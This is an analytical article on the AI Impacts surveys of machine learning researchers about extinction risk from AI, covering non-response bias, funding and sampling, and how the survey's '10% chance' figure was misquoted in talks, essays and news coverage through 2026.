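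Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the 2023 invitation, as she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She told Scientific American she suspected that the survey would over-represent people with less email to answer or a strong wish to be heard, and so "more junior people". The response rates support her suspicion, as researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

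Highly cited respondents held much the same views as respondents overall. In the 2023 survey, 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was 48% among those with over 20 years in their field, so a shortage of veterans may have raised the overall figure slightly.

Other imbalances have small or opposite effects. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but the median answer on extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Women were also under-represented and tended to give less extreme answers, but they made up only about a tenth of each group. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10% on extinction, compared with 5% for those with one from Europe or North America.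 Including a proportionate number of researchers from Asia would have made the survey's answers slightly more pessimistic.

These checks can't detect differences in attitude between researchers of the same age, university and citation count. Two such researchers may disagree about whether speculation on the far future is worth 15 minutes of their time, and that disagreement may well be correlated with their views on extinction.

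Grace's best evidence on attitudes is that the median was still 5% among 2023 respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of advanced AI. Such people are unlikely to have joined a survey to campaign on the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about it "a great deal", and this group would include most safety researchers. Even if everyone in the group had given at least 10% on the five-outcome question, leaving them out would lower the share of 2023 respondents who did so only from 38% to 31%.

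This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result, but a weaker one to the possibility that sceptics stayed away, because removing the keenest respondents does not bring back the people who refused. Dietterich, who declined the 2023 survey, is one known case. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Only twelve out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they feared the consequences of such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones. Grace treats this as a hint that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks that unlikely.

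If some sceptics avoided the 2022 survey, the effect would be modest. If a tenth of the 3,712 people who did not respond would have given less than 10%, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 10% would be 44% instead of 48%. Far more sceptics would have to have avoided the survey to change the result much. There is no sign that they did, but twelve volunteers are a poor basis for ruling it out.

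### Money and affiliations

Scientific American reported that some researchers suspected the effective altruism movement of influencing the 2023 survey through its funding of AI Impacts. On the results page for the 2022 survey, AI Impacts thanks the FTX Future Fund, another funder from the movement, for encouraging the project, though the fund went bankrupt before it could pay for any of it.

Grace told the magazine that the complaint that she and her colleagues were effective altruists was "probably hard to head off". She said that she had written at length on the counterarguments to the idea that AI will cause human extinction, and that opinion within AI Impacts was more varied than people think. In the FAQ she added that funding for such work had been easy to find, so there was little reason to please any one funder. Much of the money went to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and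 she thought it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce the same bias as a favour.

The reply addresses deliberate distortion, for which nobody has produced evidence. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can recalculate the medians. A more realistic worry is that people who already took extinction seriously chose to ask about it, as they plainly did. That affects which subjects the survey covers and how much attention its results get. It could make the respondents unrepresentative only if people knew who was behind the survey and this affected whether they replied.

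### Which researchers the survey covers

Even if everyone invited had responded, the survey would have described only people with a paper at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Mitchell objected that even the wider 2023 survey left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. A survey about the social effects of AI might be expected to include them, since they are the top venues for people who study those effects.

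Lilly had nearly the opposite complaint, that the group was too broad for everyone in it to be an expert. Christiano answered that the aim had been to survey machine learning researchers, not specialists in risk. NeurIPS and ICML are reasonable choices for that aim. Researchers from the four venues added in 2023 held similar views, which suggests that it did not matter much which technical conferences AI Impacts picked. The choice of venues may matter more for ethics researchers, whose opinions none of the AI Impacts surveys set out to measure.

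## How the figure was quoted and used

Grace's post announcing the results in August 2022 was exact about who had answered ("48% of respondents gave at least 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome") but looser about extinction. Its main text mentions "human extinction from AI in general" and leaves the rest of the question, about permanent and severe disempowerment, to a footnote. AI Impacts' results page put the two extinction questions under the headings "Extinction from AI" and "Extinction from human failure to control AI", with the full wording underneath. Anyone skimming either page could have concluded that AI Impacts had asked about extinction alone.

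The numbers reached a wide audience only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI Impacts' list of notable citations, last updated in May 2023, has ten entries. Nine are from 2023, and five of those are from The New York Times.

### From a talk to a headline

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, were already well-known critics of social media when they gave their talk "The AI Dilemma", which MercatorNet's *Will AI end civilization?* dates to 9 March 2023. Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction "from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more. The Center writes on its page for the talk, *The AI Dilemma*, that it wanted to pass on what people inside AI labs were saying, and that it took the slides to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

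Two weeks later, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) cited the figure in a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. They attributed it to a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" and wrote that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction "(or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)" from future AI systems.

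In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in Time magazine on 25 April, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) wrote that "half of AI researchers" put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more. Later in the article, he attributed this estimate to "half of all AI researchers".

News sites repeated these versions. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses* (2023) repeated the claim from The New York Times with the number 700, and Futurism reprinted Tegmark's sentence. BroBible's headline for an article about the talk, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers "Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct"*, left out the probability.

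| Version | Whose view | Of what outcome | From what cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss-of-control question | About half of 162 respondents | At least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Human inability to control future advanced AI |
| Harris, in the talk | Half of AI researchers | At least a 10% chance of extinction | Inability to control AI |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700" | At least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment | Future AI systems |
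| Tegmark | Half of AI researchers | At least a 10% chance of extinction | AI |
| BroBible, headline | Half of AI researchers | Extinction "could" happen | AI |

Harari and colleagues kept the disempowerment clause and limited the claim to "those surveyed", so their version is the most careful of the four public ones on those two points. But a reader would take half of "over 700" to mean more than 350 people, when the real number was somewhere above 80. The respondents were also not all "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". AI Impacts chose them because they had published at two conferences, regardless of employer.

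The essay also omits the words about human inability to control AI, so its sentence describes the general extinction question, which had a median answer of 5%. Only the loss-of-control question had a median of 10%, and Harris's wording in the talk confirms that the figure came from that question.

The "half" is therefore not a rounded version of the 48% in Grace's post, which comes from the five-outcome question that 559 people answered. The two figures are easy to confuse because about half of the respondents gave 10% or more in each case. Tegmark could have used either one, because his link goes to the whole results page.

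Stated accurately, the finding is that about half of the 162 machine learning researchers who answered one question in the 2022 survey estimated at least a 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

### The fact-checks

The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) recounts an interview in which the technology journalist Kara Swisher told Harris that the claim came from a survey without peer review, based on one question with around 150 responses. Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey," but the essay he co-wrote, which came out weeks later, relied on that one survey.

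In spring 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a fact-check of the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk, and found the claim unconvincing. Her most quoted finding is that, of the 162 respondents to the loss-of-control question, only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher".

Mitchell's count of 81 people who answered 10% or more is hard to reconcile with the published median of 10%. With 162 answers in ascending order, the median is the midpoint between the 81st and the 82nd. If her count were exact, the 81st answer would be below 10%. The middle two answers would then most likely be 5% and 10%, giving a median of 7.5%. A median of exactly 10% would normally require at least 82 people at 10% or above, and probably more, since so many respondents favour round numbers. A LessWrong commenter who had gone through the data counted 62 people at 20% or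 higher. Mitchell's count may be a few people short, or she and AI Impacts may have cleaned the answers differently. Either way, "half" is a fair description of this group, though perhaps slightly too low.

In the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, built on Mitchell's count. Weiss-Blatt found that the AI Dilemma talk cited the survey three times, called the claim false, and asked The New York Times and Time for corrections. Time's online version still had both of Tegmark's sentences in August 2026.

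Weiss-Blatt was right that 81 people can't simply be turned into "half of all AI researchers". She stressed that the field has hundreds of thousands of members, but whether the people who answered were typical matters more, because pollsters routinely describe whole countries from a thousand interviews. Her article also wrongly describes the people contacted as attendees of the conferences rather than authors, and it paraphrases the claim as saying that human extinction "is coming", which neither essay had said. She thought it no coincidence that the survey had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey, and it published this one in 2025.

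Mathias Sundin wrote the fact-check that Warp News published on 9 May. According to the link-sharing site Upcarta, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge recommended it a day later as "worth reading". Sundin pointed out that the same data would support an optimistic headline. The median for "extremely good" outcomes was 10%, so at least half of the respondents gave a 10% chance or more to something like a rapid growth in human flourishing, and a headline written like those of 2023 could have attributed that view to "half of AI researchers".

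### Corrections on the forums

Forum members, many of them worried about AI themselves, made some of the same corrections. When LessWrong users discussed Tegmark's essay, one called its claim about half of AI researchers misleading, because it applied only to the 17% who had responded. Another agreed that people should mention the response rate, but doubted that a higher one would change the result and offered to consider a bet on it.

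A further reply said that only 149 people had answered "that particular question". This was a new mistake, because those 149 had answered the general extinction question, which had a median of 5%. The Daily Beast made the same mistake in correcting the figure. It reported that 3% of the experts contacted had answered the question behind Harris's claim, but 3% is the share who answered the general question.

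*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a forum post about why machine learning researchers seem so calm, originally used the phrase "48% of researchers". One commenter objected that the figure covered only those who had agreed to take part, and expected worried people to be more likely to do so. Another recalled that the invitation had not advertised a survey about doom, but still considered the wording a mistake. The author had thought the limitation obvious, but changed the text to "In a survey".

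A third exchange concerned a post that had garbled the statistics. Its author was trying to get them right and had the results page open, but first wrote that a "median 10%" of people believed AI would cause extinction, the kind of misreading that Grace warned against. After a correction, the post said that 48% had given "a median 10% chance", which still made no sense. A second correction changed this to "at least a 10% chance".

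### The aeroplane and the asteroid

Harari and colleagues opened their essay by asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board. They wrote that AI companies are in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane". Harris promoted the talk with a picture of a crashed aircraft. In Tegmark's version, half of all astronomers give an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity.

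The Daily Beast quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a professor who writes about AI risk, calling the aeroplane analogy "wildly misleading". Sundin objected that no such aeroplane exists yet. Engineers who warn about a finished aircraft can consult drawings, test results and the crash records of earlier models, so their 10% would suggest a known fault. Astronomers can likewise calculate an asteroid's path from observations. The survey's respondents were guessing about machines that nobody had built, and their 10% may express little more than uncertainty.

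Sundin's point is a good reason not to treat the survey as a safety inspection, but it doesn't make the warning irrelevant. If half the designers of a planned aircraft thought it had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone on board, it would be sensible to find out why before building it. The advice changes from "don't board" to "investigate the design", which is a weaker conclusion than the essay's but still a serious one.

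The misquotations make little difference to the essay's argument. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing, or even 1%, so the lower median would have worked just as well. A bigger weakness of the analogy is that a passenger who stays at home loses only a trip. Respondents to the five-outcome question gave an average probability of 24% to extremely good outcomes and 14% to extremely bad ones, so they saw a lot to lose by not building advanced AI. Harari and colleagues reply that the height of a skyscraper doesn't matter if its foundation collapses. That is true, but it doesn't settle how large a chance of collapse is worth accepting.

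### Do researchers knowingly endanger everyone?

In March 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Grace's graph of individual answers made a harsher argument. The commenter found the results shocking, and argued that almost all machine learning researchers seem to understand that they might be the villains but carry on anyway, perhaps out of curiosity or ambition. The commenter added that anyone with integrity would stop and reconsider. Another participant suggested that a news article presenting the survey properly might rally public support for restrictions on AI.

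One reply was that most researchers don't think their own work is dangerous or leads towards anything dangerous, and that most of them are right. The first commenter answered that Cold War weapons scientists could tell themselves similar stories, since someone who built rockets could point out that other people built the warheads. The reply was that machine learning is more like aeronautical engineering as a whole, and that it would seem unfair for a protester against nuclear missiles to shout at someone running wind-tunnel simulations for cars, even if the same methods help missile designers.

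The survey supports the accusation less than the commenter thought. All three risk questions concern AI as a whole rather than the respondent's own research. A quarter of the respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at zero, so "almost all" is wrong. Researchers also disagree about whether slowing down would help. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate than the current one while 39% chose a faster one.

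The accusation is stronger against researchers who build the most capable systems and themselves expect disaster. Another reply in the thread defended even them, arguing that anyone who quits will be replaced by somebody who cares less about safety. Making that defence means accepting that the work is dangerous. It is also convenient for the person making it, though it might still be true in a particular case.

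### What Grace wanted the figure for

Grace herself uses the results much more modestly. She wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ that people have often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. If that were true, it would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured. The survey answers show that it is false, and she thinks this is a reason to investigate the danger seriously.

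The survey doesn't need to be very precise to refute the claim that no researchers take the risk seriously. Even if everyone who didn't answer would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 10%, about 6% of all those contacted put it at 10% or more. Few informed critics would make so absolute a claim, though. Tegmark quotes a more typical dismissal from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who in 2016 compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The survey shows that many of Ng's colleagues disagree with him, but it doesn't settle who is right.

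Her other reason is that nobody can avoid guessing about the future. A government deciding whether to regulate a technology or rush it already relies on such guesses, and Grace would rather it considered those of many fairly well-informed people than relied on its own unstated ones. She advises treating the numbers as rough estimates that call for "urgent more dedicated analysis", not as something to act on exactly, whereas the aeroplane comparison requires much more trust in them.

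### Quoting the odds in 2026

Reporting on the later surveys repeated some of the old problems. In January 2024 Semafor wrote that nearly 58% of researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". That figure was the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so it left out people who answered 2%, who also think AI could do this. Grace and colleagues now give a range, reporting that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. They once write "greater than 10%" where they mean "at least 10%", which matters because so many respondents answer exactly 10%.

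By September 2026, the most widely repeated odds came from named individuals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. CBS News used the figure in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

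An estimate like Hubinger's avoids several of the problems of 2023 because it has a named source and a deadline, and concerns only extinction. But it represents only one person, and people who collect such estimates can choose whom to include. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a campaign page from If Anyone Builds It, quotes specialists at 50%, 70% and over 80%, compared with the survey's median of 5%. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, partly because they suspected that a few powerful voices were dominating the debate.

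Estimates for different outcomes are still grouped together. Axios lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction alongside the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. It also reuses the aeroplane analogy, but now Boeing's head of safety warns before take-off about the next generation of aircraft. This partly answers Sundin's objection, since Boeing has yet to build the dangerous aeroplane.

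Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of "those questioned" in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Unlike Tegmark's sentence, this summary limits the claim to the people who took part, but the headline still uses "AI researchers".
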